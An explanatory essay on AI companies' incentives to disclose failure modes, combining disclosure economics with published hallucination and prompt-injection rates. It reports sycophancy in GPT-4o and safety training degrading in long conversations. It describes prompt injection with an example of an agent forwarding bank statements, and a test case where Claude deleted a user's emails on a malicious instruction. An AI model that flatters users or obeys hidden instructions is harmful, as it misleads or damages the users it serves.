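# Why AI companies would or would not warn users about their products' failure modes

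## The failures at issue and the places where users could be told

A failure mode is a known way a product goes wrong, as distinct from a single accident. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, which answer questions in conversation, have several, and so do agents, which send emails, edit files or buy things on a user's behalf. Both run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

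AI companies test their products before release, so they know a good deal about how those products fail. They publish part of what they find, but much less of it reaches users. Cleaveland and Newman (2023) observed in *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* that the industry had no standard way of telling users about risk. The dispute is over whether a company has good reason to tell them without such a standard.

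### Invented facts

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that attributed made-up books to real authors, one of several embarrassing errors described in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

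OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from fluent text that isn't labeled true or false. Mistakes in spelling and brackets disappear as models grow because these follow regular patterns, but a little-known person's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn. OpenAI compares predicting such a birthday to sorting photographs of pets by the pets' dates of birth, which no amount of skill at reading pictures would make possible.

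Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's account, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing gives a higher average score than "I don't know", however poor the odds. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

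Accuracy scores can hide how often a model gives false answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Both models are now outdated and these rates don't describe current products, but there is still a trade-off between attempting more questions and giving fewer false answers.

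OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. It also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. So a company cannot truthfully promise a chatbot that answers every question correctly, but it can try to build one that responds "I don't know" when it can't find the answer.

### Broken rules

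Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and also add standing instructions and filters. In Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, the user's message, the conversation so far and the company's instructions all pass through several filters before a model answers. Microsoft (2026) explains this in a "transparency note", a long help page on how the product works and where it falls short. None of these layers is fully secure. A trained refusal is a tendency learned from examples, and an unusual enough input can fall outside what those examples covered. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its maker's rules.

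Prompt injection exploits a related weakness. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model obeys them against its user's interest. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the content it opens as the same kind of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort the week's email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward bank statements to a stranger. If the attack works, the agent forwards them, and the user may see nothing unusual.

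Jailbreaking and prompt injection call for different warnings. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually knows it, and the people who most need to hear that the rules can fail are often others, such as parents or a business that has put the chatbot on its website. With prompt injection, the user is the victim and has done nothing unusual. Microsoft's documents treat the two differently. In its consumer terms of use for Copilot, Microsoft (2025) mentions jailbreaking only as something users must not do. In the transparency note of August 2026, Microsoft cautions that agents may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and tells users to monitor results closely, especially where an agent's actions could be irreversible or could expose passwords.

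### Changes of character

Makers also give a chatbot a polite, helpful character that is honest within limits. Persona instability is a model's drift from that character and the standards its maker intended, often in long or emotional conversations. The best-known form of bad character in a chatbot is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. A model can be sycophantic from the first message, without any drift.

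The standard example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users soon noticed that the model had begun to praise them extravagantly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the behaviour as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The company had been using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model. People tend to like agreement in the moment, so a model trained on their immediate reactions learns to agree. In a fuller postmortem, summarised in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality faults as it would for any other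 safety risk.

OpenAI made a more serious admission four months later, on August 26. Its post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that a spokesperson repeated the point to the press the next day. Maria and Matt Raine, the California couple who filed the lawsuit, say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

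This fact is especially useful because users can see for themselves how long a conversation has run, and they would naturally assume that a chatbot that has behaved well for three hours will continue to do so. OpenAI published it on its website after the "recent heartbreaking cases" that the post mentions.

OpenAI has since worked on the fault itself. According to The Decoder, the company later said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, and the model's score for handling suicide-related conversations rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announces updates meant to catch risk that builds up gradually over a conversation.

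*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the kind of conversation matters as well as its length. It studied several models with downloadable weights and found a direction in their internal activity that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, and those that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, tended to move it away from that character, while coding work mostly kept it there. If the same holds for commercial chatbots, people who use a chatbot as a confidant are the most exposed to drift, and programmers may never see it.

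### Where a company can tell users

A company that wants to disclose any of this has at least six places to do it.

| Place | Who sees it | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Line under the chat box | Nearly every user, at every visit | One sentence, with no task and no error rate |
| The model's own answer | The user who asked, at the moment of use | Can concern a single claim |
| Label on a feature | People about to use that feature | Names the feature and sometimes the danger |
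| Terms of use | Few users; mostly lawyers | Broad and legal in wording |
| System card | Researchers, journalists, some business customers | Test results for a particular model |
| Investor prospectus | Investors, analysts and their lawyers | Detailed, but about risks to the company |

The warnings under the chat box are nearly the same across products, though the wording changes from time to time. In 2025 ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." Google's was "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Each applies equally to every answer, right or wrong, so none helps a user decide which answer to check. They also fit hallucination much better than the other failures. Double-checking a fact doesn't help when an agent has already forwarded an email, and a person in distress late in a long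 conversation isn't looking for factual mistakes.

The model's own answer is potentially the best place for a warning, because the warning can accompany doubtful claims and be left off solid ones. The SimpleQA results suggest how this might work, since when a model declines half the questions, each refusal is a disclosure. But the warning comes from the same system that is liable to fail. Cleaveland and Newman recount the case of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the precedents it had given him were real. ChatGPT said they were, and he submitted them to a court, but they were fabricated.

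A label on a feature is less exact than this but doesn't depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels are the main example.

System cards, the technical reports that companies publish with their models, contain the most detail, but their content is perhaps the worst matched to its audience. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a 60-page system card, in which it conceded that its safeguards "are limited and remain brittle in some cases". Cleaveland and Newman found that ChatGPT's welcome screen listed three limitations: it might "occasionally" produce incorrect information, it might occasionally produce harmful or biased content, and it had little information about the world after 2021. That comparison is over three years old and the screens have changed, but companies still mostly give the public a sentence and specialists a long document.

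Blog posts and help pages fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's account of the long-conversation problem and Microsoft's warning about hidden instructions are plainly written and fairly specific, but users have to look for them or hear of them in the news. Ordinary users are even less likely to see a prospectus, such as Anthropic's. It is meant to tell investors what could hurt the business, so it includes failures that hurt users because they might lead to lawsuits or lost sales.

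### Copilot's terms and Copilot's marketing

A company that uses several channels can describe the same product in incompatible ways. In the Copilot terms that took effect on October 24, 2025, under a heading for important disclosures and warnings, Microsoft stated that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only". It also said that Copilot could make mistakes, that users shouldn't rely on it for important advice, and that they used it at their own risk. Android Authority (2026) likened the disclaimer to one a psychic uses. Meanwhile, Microsoft was promoting Copilot as a tool to "transform the way you work", as The Next Web (2026) pointed out when the clause began to circulate widely in early April 2026.

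In a statement to Windows Latest (2026), Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, said it was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today", and promised to change it in the next update. This explanation is partly right. Terms from 2023 already described the services as being for entertainment, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. But the exact sentence that caused the trouble was in the October 2025 terms and not in those earlier versions. Microsoft had just rewritten the terms that October to be "clearer and simpler". It had also added terms for Copilot Actions, which are tasks that Copilot carries out for the user, and made the user "solely responsible" for those tasks.

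Some of the mockery went too far, because it partly contrasted one product's terms with another product's advertising. The terms covered the consumer Copilot and excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software, unless a particular app stated otherwise. That defence is now harder to make. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) reports that Microsoft began merging the two apps in August 2026. The transparency note for individual users also now promotes Copilot as a way to get "from idea to finished work".

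It is less clear whether Microsoft has kept its promise. The clause was still online when Windows Latest reported on it on April 10. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes to the wider Microsoft Services Agreement, effective September 30, 2026, lists a renamed Copilot section and a clearer account of which versions the agreement covers, but does not mention entertainment. Because the clause belongs to a separate document, this omission does not show whether Microsoft kept its promise.

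Rivals' terms give similar warnings in less colourful language. ITPro quotes xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, asking users not to treat output as "the sole source of truth", language that OpenAI shares, and Anthropic warning that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate". The Copilot episode also suggests that few people read such documents. Microsoft had been describing its chatbot as entertainment since 2023, but the description did not become news until 2026.

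### Warning and disclaiming

Copilot's paperwork contains three kinds of statement, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about disclosure. "It can make mistakes" is a general warning, which doesn't specify where or how often the product errs. The caution that hidden instructions may deceive an agent is a targeted warning, because it names the feature in which failure is likely, so users know when to pay attention. "Use Copilot at your own risk" is a disclaimer, meant to limit what the company answers for, whether or not it also informs anyone. A sentence can be both a warning and a disclaimer. "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" informs users, though they must work out what counts as important, and it also prepares the company's defence against a user who relied on it.

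A company may have good reason to publish disclaimers and general warnings but little reason to publish targeted ones, which might put someone off using a feature. There are four views about targeted warnings. The first is that they benefit the company, because users who know where a product fails will trust it more where it works. The second is that competition discourages them, since a company that speaks plainly about a fault all chatbots share may lose customers to those that keep quiet. People who hold the second view often come to the third, that only law will produce useful warnings. The fourth is that companies should fix the product rather than ask users to watch for its faults.

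## The case that warning users pays

Suppose a paralegal asks a chatbot 100 questions in a week. Ten answers are wrong, and nine of those are among the 20 that cite court cases. If she knows only that the chatbot can make mistakes, she must either check all 100 answers or risk relying on a wrong one. If the company tells her that the chatbot is least reliable when it cites cases, she can check just those 20 answers and catch nine of the ten errors. At five minutes a check, this saves her more than six hours compared with checking all 100, and it gives her a better reason to keep paying for the product.

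This is the most direct argument that a targeted warning benefits the company that gives it. It assumes that the company knows where the errors cluster and that the user won't cancel her subscription after hearing about them.

Economists also argue that even a company that would prefer to keep quiet may lose more customers by staying silent than by telling the truth. This argument doesn't depend on how useful the warning is.

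### How silence unravels

A buyer who knows that a seller has information should treat silence as bad news, since a seller with good news would have shared it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), reached this conclusion independently. Economists call the disclosure that results from this inference "unravelling".

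In a simple example, five companies have chatbots that give wrong answers 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. Users know the five rates but not which company has which. A company can publish its true rate or stay silent, but it can't lie. Users judge each silent company by the average rate of all the silent ones.

| Companies still silent | Rate that users assume for each | Who gains by publishing |
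|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | The companies at 2% and 4% |
| 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | The company at 6% |
| 8%, 10% | 9% | The company at 8% |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

While no company publishes its failure rate, users assume that every company's rate is 6%. The two best companies have lower rates, so they publish them. Users then assume a rate of 8% for the companies that are still silent. The company at 6% had nothing to gain from publishing at first, but now it does, so it publishes too. The company at 8% follows for the same reason. The worst company can stay silent, but users have worked out its rate by elimination.

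Even without a legal requirement or unusual honesty, the company at 8% publishes its embarrassing figure because users would otherwise assume a worse one. The economists Hotz and Xiao observe that if real markets worked this way, the common concern about ill-informed consumers would be misplaced. They argue that what companies disclose voluntarily can still differ from what they would disclose under a legal requirement.

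The result holds only if publishing the information is cheap and users know the company has it, can verify it, and distrust a company that stays silent. Chatbots don't fully meet any of these conditions.

### Do chatbots meet the conditions?

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), analyzed what happens when a seller might not know its product's quality. Suppose a company's error rate is equally likely to be any of the five rates, and there is a 50% chance that the company never measured it. If the company did measure and found 8%, it can stay silent, and users won't be able to tell it from a company that never measured. Users who reason correctly will estimate a silent company's error rate at about 6.9%. A company that finds 8% or 10% therefore gains by staying silent, and only one that finds 6% or less will publish.

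Users can safely assume that a large AI company tests for hallucination, but they can't tell whether it has measured how often its chatbot invents court cases or how much the chatbot's character changes after three hours of conversation. Published tests often don't answer such questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test that uses conversations users had flagged for factual errors, and cautions that error rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use. The card also covers long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, with a similar caution. When The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, readers could learn that the new model hallucinated less than the old one, but not how often it would mislead them.

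Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) added a cost of disclosure. Suppose that publishing hurts each of the five companies as much as an extra 2.5 percentage points of error would. The companies at 2% and 4% still publish. The company at 6% doesn't, because publishing would leave it as badly off as a company at 8.5%, while users assume only 8% if it stays silent. Unravelling stops there, and three of the five companies stay silent.

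Measuring how often a product fails can be expensive for an AI company, though publishing the result costs almost nothing. To test one model's browser agent in 2026, Anthropic had professional attackers make ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, according to VentureBeat, and it ran a week-long bounty for outsiders. A bad result also brings bad publicity, which probably hurts the company more than the expense of testing.

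Verification is easiest for prompt injection, because the security firm Gray Swan tests several makers' models with its own collection of attacks, but the published figures still disagree. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's published comparison, which is based on Gray Swan's test. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other maker, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks or different versions of Sol.

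OpenAI's in-house test and Anthropic's comparison rank the variants of GPT-5.6 differently. In Anthropic's comparison, Sol was the hardest of the three variants to attack and Luna the easiest, at 43.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own averages for attacks hidden in outside content, which were lower for Luna (2.94%) than for Sol (3.77%). A buyer could therefore cite a published number to defend choosing either one.

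The condition that matters most for ordinary users is that they distrust silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or withholds it, but can't lie about it. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate. If unravelling worked perfectly, only a sender with a 1 would stay silent, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1.

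In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so senders gained by withholding. This happened when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses, and chatbot users mostly don't get it either. A user misled by an invented fact may never find out, and one who does still doesn't learn what the company knew beforehand. In the five-company example, if users kept assuming 6% for any silent company, the companies at 8% and 10% could stay silent indefinitely. The experiment's summary on VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

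Businesses that buy AI are better placed than consumers to notice when a supplier doesn't disclose a figure, because they have security teams and can ask for it. In early 2026 VentureBeat reported that procurement teams were starting to ask suppliers for measured security data on their agents, and it later advised them to treat a product as untested if its maker had published no attack rate for it. The theory of unravelling requires buyers to distrust silence in this way, so if unravelling happens anywhere in this industry, it should happen first among corporate customers.

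### Lower expectations and greater trust

Warning users can also benefit a company when they would infer nothing from its silence, because customers judge a product against what they expected of it. Richard Oliver described this pattern in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). A user who expects a rough draft won't mind finding two errors in it, while a user who expects an expert's work may cancel. This gives a company a reason to lower expectations, but mainly among people who have already signed up, because high expectations lead people to sign up.

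Admitting a flaw may also make the rest of a company's claims more believable. Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared one-sided messages with "two-sided" ones, which include points against their own case. Daniel O'Keefe's review of these experiments, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the objections they raised, and generally less persuasive if they didn't. This disadvantage seemed much smaller for advertisements.

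By this standard, the line under the chat box, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is the weaker kind of admission because it doesn't say what the company has done about them. A company does better to admit a specific fault and describe what it has done about it. This gives companies more reason to warn about faults they have partly fixed than about faults they don't know how to fix, though users may need the latter warnings more.

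Some AI executives have publicly warned against trusting AI too much. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the first episode of the company's podcast that people trust ChatGPT very highly even though AI hallucinates. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said, as NDTV reported. He also called for honesty about the product's limitations, according to India.com's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust* (2025). In November 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that people shouldn't blindly trust what AI tools tell them.

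Remarks like these do a company very little harm. Altman was describing a fault of AI in general, so he gave nobody a reason to prefer Gemini or Claude. In the unravelling argument, disclosure wins customers because worse companies can't match it, but every rival could truthfully have said what Altman said. He may have come across as candid, and a few listeners may have started checking the answers they got, but he didn't tell them which answers to check.

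### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a more specific warning, a standard label for "a short list of existing capabilities" in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. The label applies to network-related features, whose most common danger is prompt injection. In Codex, for example, a developer who wants to give the agent internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what will change, what risks this may introduce and when such access is appropriate. Few places are better for a warning, since people see it while they can still decide against the feature.

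OpenAI said that some users may be comfortable with the risks and that users should be able to decide for themselves. It also promised to remove the label from a feature once safeguards had improved enough for general use, which would give it good news to announce.

OpenAI introduced the labels together with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts or disables features an attacker could use to extract private data, including live web access and ChatGPT's agent mode. It first offered the setting to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. In O'Keefe's terms, OpenAI raised an objection, that some features are risky, and answered it by giving users a way to switch them off.

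OpenAI's carefully worded warning describes the risks as ones that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". This is fair, since no company has solved prompt injection, but it attributes the problem to the whole industry and so avoids any comparison with rivals. The label also doesn't include a rate. Users can learn from it that internet access adds risk, but not whether Codex is riskier than a competing product.

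According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers the labelled features on an optional, early-access basis, "outside of the standard representations and warranties" that it makes for its generally available services. A user who switches one on therefore gets a clear, targeted warning and loses some of the company's usual promises. The label is also a disclaimer, which may help OpenAI if a user sues.

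OpenAI mostly gained the freedom to offer useful features before it could make them safe, to people willing to accept the risk, while promising them less. Users are still better off with the label than without it. But the label isn't evidence that warnings attract customers. Showing that would require knowing how many people see the label and continue, and whether they stay with ChatGPT longer than people who never saw it, and the announcement gives neither figure.

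### Anthropic's attack rates

Anthropic's disclosures about its browser agent come closer to what Grossman and Milgrom had in mind, because they include numbers. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced an extension that lets Claude click buttons, fill in forms and read pages in a user's browser. Anthropic had run 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, before the new safeguards, a malicious email claimed that the user's emails needed to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic advised users to start with sites they trusted and avoid using the extension on sites with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information.

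Publishing the failure rate immediately drew criticism of a kind that a competitor could avoid by publishing no figure. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

Few sales were at risk, though, because Anthropic had limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. The published rates fell as the product reached more users.

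| Date | Who could use the extension | Attacks that succeeded despite safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | 123 test cases |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment |
| August 2026 | All paying subscribers | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model | Stronger attacks from professional testers |

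Anthropic says it widened access because the safeguards had improved, which is what a careful company should do. In November it still described a rate of about 1% as "meaningful risk". It said it published the rates to help customers make informed decisions about using the product and to encourage the rest of the industry to invest in the problem. A more cynical explanation is that a company risks little by publishing a bad rate when the product has 1,000 users, and waits for a good rate before selling it to everyone.

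The cynical explanation doesn't fit everything Anthropic has published. In February 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public with a system card that showed how often attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic also acknowledged in the card for Opus 4.8 that some coding results were worse than the previous model's. However, these admissions appeared in documents of over 200 pages, where few subscribers would look. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement for ordinary customers, describes prompt injection and calls it "a moving target", but doesn't repeat the earlier advice to avoid sites with sensitive information.

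Published rates can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.5 in 2026 with stronger attacks, 16.7% succeeded against the best safeguards available in November 2025, compared with the 1.4% it had published that month. Both figures may be accurate, since each measures the model against a particular set of attacks, and attackers had improved. But a customer who took 1.4% as a lasting property of the product would have been badly mistaken. The rates also don't measure a user's chance of being robbed, which depends on how often anyone attacks as well.

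### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic gained good press. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in late 2025 that a strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% within 100 attempts. These are poor results, but the article still reported that Claude was ahead, since attack success rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as high as 92%. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was more enthusiastic, though it explained that the 0% attack success rate held only with two extra layers of protection switched on.

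For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 31.5% was the highest rate any leading company had published that spring, but VentureBeat counted the disclosure in Anthropic's favour because the others had published nothing comparable. It also warned businesses that the 0.5% applied only to Anthropic's own products, since a company that builds its own agent on the same model doesn't get those safeguards.

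In this case, journalists writing for corporate buyers, at least, gave Anthropic credit for publishing a bad figure and held its rivals' silence against them. It is much harder to say whether this brought Anthropic any customers, because Opus 5 was also more capable than its predecessors, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the disclosures from the effect of the better model.

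OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had a single prompt-injection score, based on attacks the company already knew about. On July 24 Anthropic published the Opus 5 comparison, in which OpenAI's models did badly. On August 3 OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its existing card for GPT-5.6, and in September it included Gray Swan's test in the card for GPT-6 Astra, with an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, and the new model's improvement was another reason to publish. Still, the sequence roughly fits unravelling, in which the company with the best figure publishes first and the next company follows even though its figure is worse.

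Google had not followed with an attack rate of its own when VentureBeat made its comparison. It claimed only that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance" to prompt injection. In the five-company example, users would have assumed the worst and Google would have had to respond, but it evidently thought it didn't need to.

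## The case that competition discourages warnings

If customers don't think worse of a company for not warning them, the company only has to consider how much a warning would hurt it. That depends largely on whether its competitors' products have the same fault.

### Two companies with the same flaw

In an invented example, companies A and B each have 500 users who pay $20 a month. Their chatbots make up court cases equally often, and most users don't know this. When company A announces the flaw, 50 users of each company stop using chatbots altogether. Another 10 of B's users move to A because they like its honesty. A is left with 460 users and takes in $800 less a month.

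Now suppose A's chatbot does make up fewer cases, and A can prove it. The announcement still drives 50 users away from each company, but 150 of B's users move to A, so A gains $2,000 a month.

| What A does | A's users | Change in A's monthly revenue | B's users | Change in B's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 500 | $0 | 500 | $0 |
| Announces a flaw that both share | 460 | −$800 | 440 | −$1,200 |
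| Announces the flaw and shows that its own product is safer | 600 | +$2,000 | 300 | −$4,000 |

When a company warns users about a flaw that competing products also have, it profits only if more users move to it than leave it. Honesty alone won't attract many people if its product is no better. Companies therefore have reason to advertise the differences between their products and keep quiet about the flaws they share.

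The result also depends on A's size. Suppose A has only 50 of the 1,000 users and, as before, a tenth of them leave and 2% of its rivals' users move to A for its honesty. A loses 5 users and gains 19. A small company could therefore profit from announcing a flaw that every company shares if it could reach its rivals' users, but the companies with the largest audiences have the most to lose from such an announcement.

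### Why an honest rival may not win customers

Economists call it "shrouding" when sellers leave a drawback unmentioned because none of them gains by teaching buyers about it. The standard account is Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). One of their examples is the inkjet printer. Manufacturers advertised the low price of the printer but not the price of ink, which cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. In a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

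A competitor with cheap ink might not win business by exposing this. Gabaix and Laibson show why with an imaginary hotel market. Hilton spends $100 to supply a room. It advertises the room for $80 and makes up the other $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which guests don't think about when they book. A rival called Transparent charges $100, gives its extras away, and warns everyone about Hilton's. Guests who hear the warning avoid Hilton's extras by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi. The inconvenience is equivalent to a $10 cost, so a stay at Hilton effectively costs them $90, which is still less than Transparent charges. The warning loses Hilton money without winning Transparent any customers, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

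Hilton keeps its informed guests only if enough other guests remain unaware, because unaware guests' spending on extras pays for the cheap rooms. If 60% of guests are unaware, Hilton collects an average of $12 in extras and competition brings its room price down to $88. Avoiding the extras costs an informed guest the equivalent of $10, for a total of $98, so she stays rather than pay $100 at Transparent. If only 40% are unaware, the room costs $92, her total is $102, and Transparent can win her over. The threshold is 50%, the $10 cost of avoiding the extras divided by their $20 price.

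Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka's *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017) studies markets where buyers can't avoid a hidden charge and sellers can't cut the advertised price any further. A company that reveals the charge can win the whole market, but informed buyers will pay less. The company must therefore weigh its current share of a large total profit against the whole of a smaller one.

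As an invented example, suppose a product is free to join, costs $5 per customer to supply, and brings in $15 per customer through unexpected charges, for a profit of $10. Customers who knew about the charges would pay at most $8 in total, leaving a profit of at most $3. A company with 40% of the market keeps quiet, because that earns it an average of $4 for every customer in the market, while telling everyone would earn it at most $3. A company with 20% would earn only $2 by keeping quiet, so it tells. Since one such company is enough to inform everybody, customers are more likely to learn about the charges in a market with many small companies than in one with a few large ones.

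This changes if informed customers would pay less than the $5 it costs to supply the product. No company, however small, can then gain by telling customers the truth, because nobody would buy the product afterwards. The same is true if informed customers would switch to a better alternative. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that companies can hide the drawbacks of bad products more reliably than those of good ones.

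### How well the theory fits chatbots

Some of this applies to chatbots. People choose a chatbot without thinking much about how it fails. Many chatbots have a free version, which competitors can't easily undercut on price. A few large companies have most of the users.

In both theories the company collects the hidden charge, but a chatbot's mistakes don't usually bring in money. When a lawyer submits invented cases to a court, the lawyer pays a fine, and none of it goes to the AI company. So unaware users don't subsidise informed ones the way unaware Hilton guests do, and the curse of debiasing doesn't apply directly. Heidhues and colleagues also consider buyers who overrate a product's quality, which is closer to chatbot users' situation, but the profits in their theory still come from the hidden charge.

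A simpler point in Gabaix and Laibson fits better. Some people who buy a $50 printer would buy no printer at all if they knew what the ink would cost, so a company that reveals the cost shrinks the market for every company, including itself. In the invented example, the 50 users who leave each company are like these people. Gabaix and Laibson add that a warning from one company may make buyers worry only about that company's product. A's departing users might then switch to B, and a rule that required both companies to warn users would remove B's advantage. Similarly, Anthropic drew criticism when it published its 11.2% attack rate, while companies that published no rate avoided such criticism.

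The argument is weakest on how many people would leave. Users already see a line under the chat box saying that chatbots make mistakes, and they keep using them. For most purposes a chatbot is probably still worth having after an honest warning, so the most pessimistic result, in which no company ever gains by warning users, doesn't describe the industry as a whole, though it may describe particular uses. For example, a lawyer who learns that a chatbot invents cases can turn to a legal database that contains only real ones. A targeted warning can therefore lose a company more business than a general one, because users learn from it when to go elsewhere.

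Gabaix and Laibson expect shrouding to weaken as buyers learn from experience and outside testers publish comparisons, but to continue as new customers arrive and companies invent new fees. Chatbot users probably learn more slowly than bank customers, because bank fees appear on a statement, while users may never discover that a chatbot invented a fact. Companies also keep adding features with faults that users haven't seen before.

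A company with a better product may still benefit from teaching buyers. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of Vanguard, which mostly sells cheap index funds and has spent decades explaining why fees matter. Its profit margins are thin, though, so it gains little from each person it persuades. In 1999 it managed $442 billion but spent only $8 million on advertising, about as much as a fund company a hundredth of its size. Anthropic's comparison of prompt-injection rates also fits the pattern of a company teaching buyers when it has the better product, since its own model had the best result when it published the comparison.

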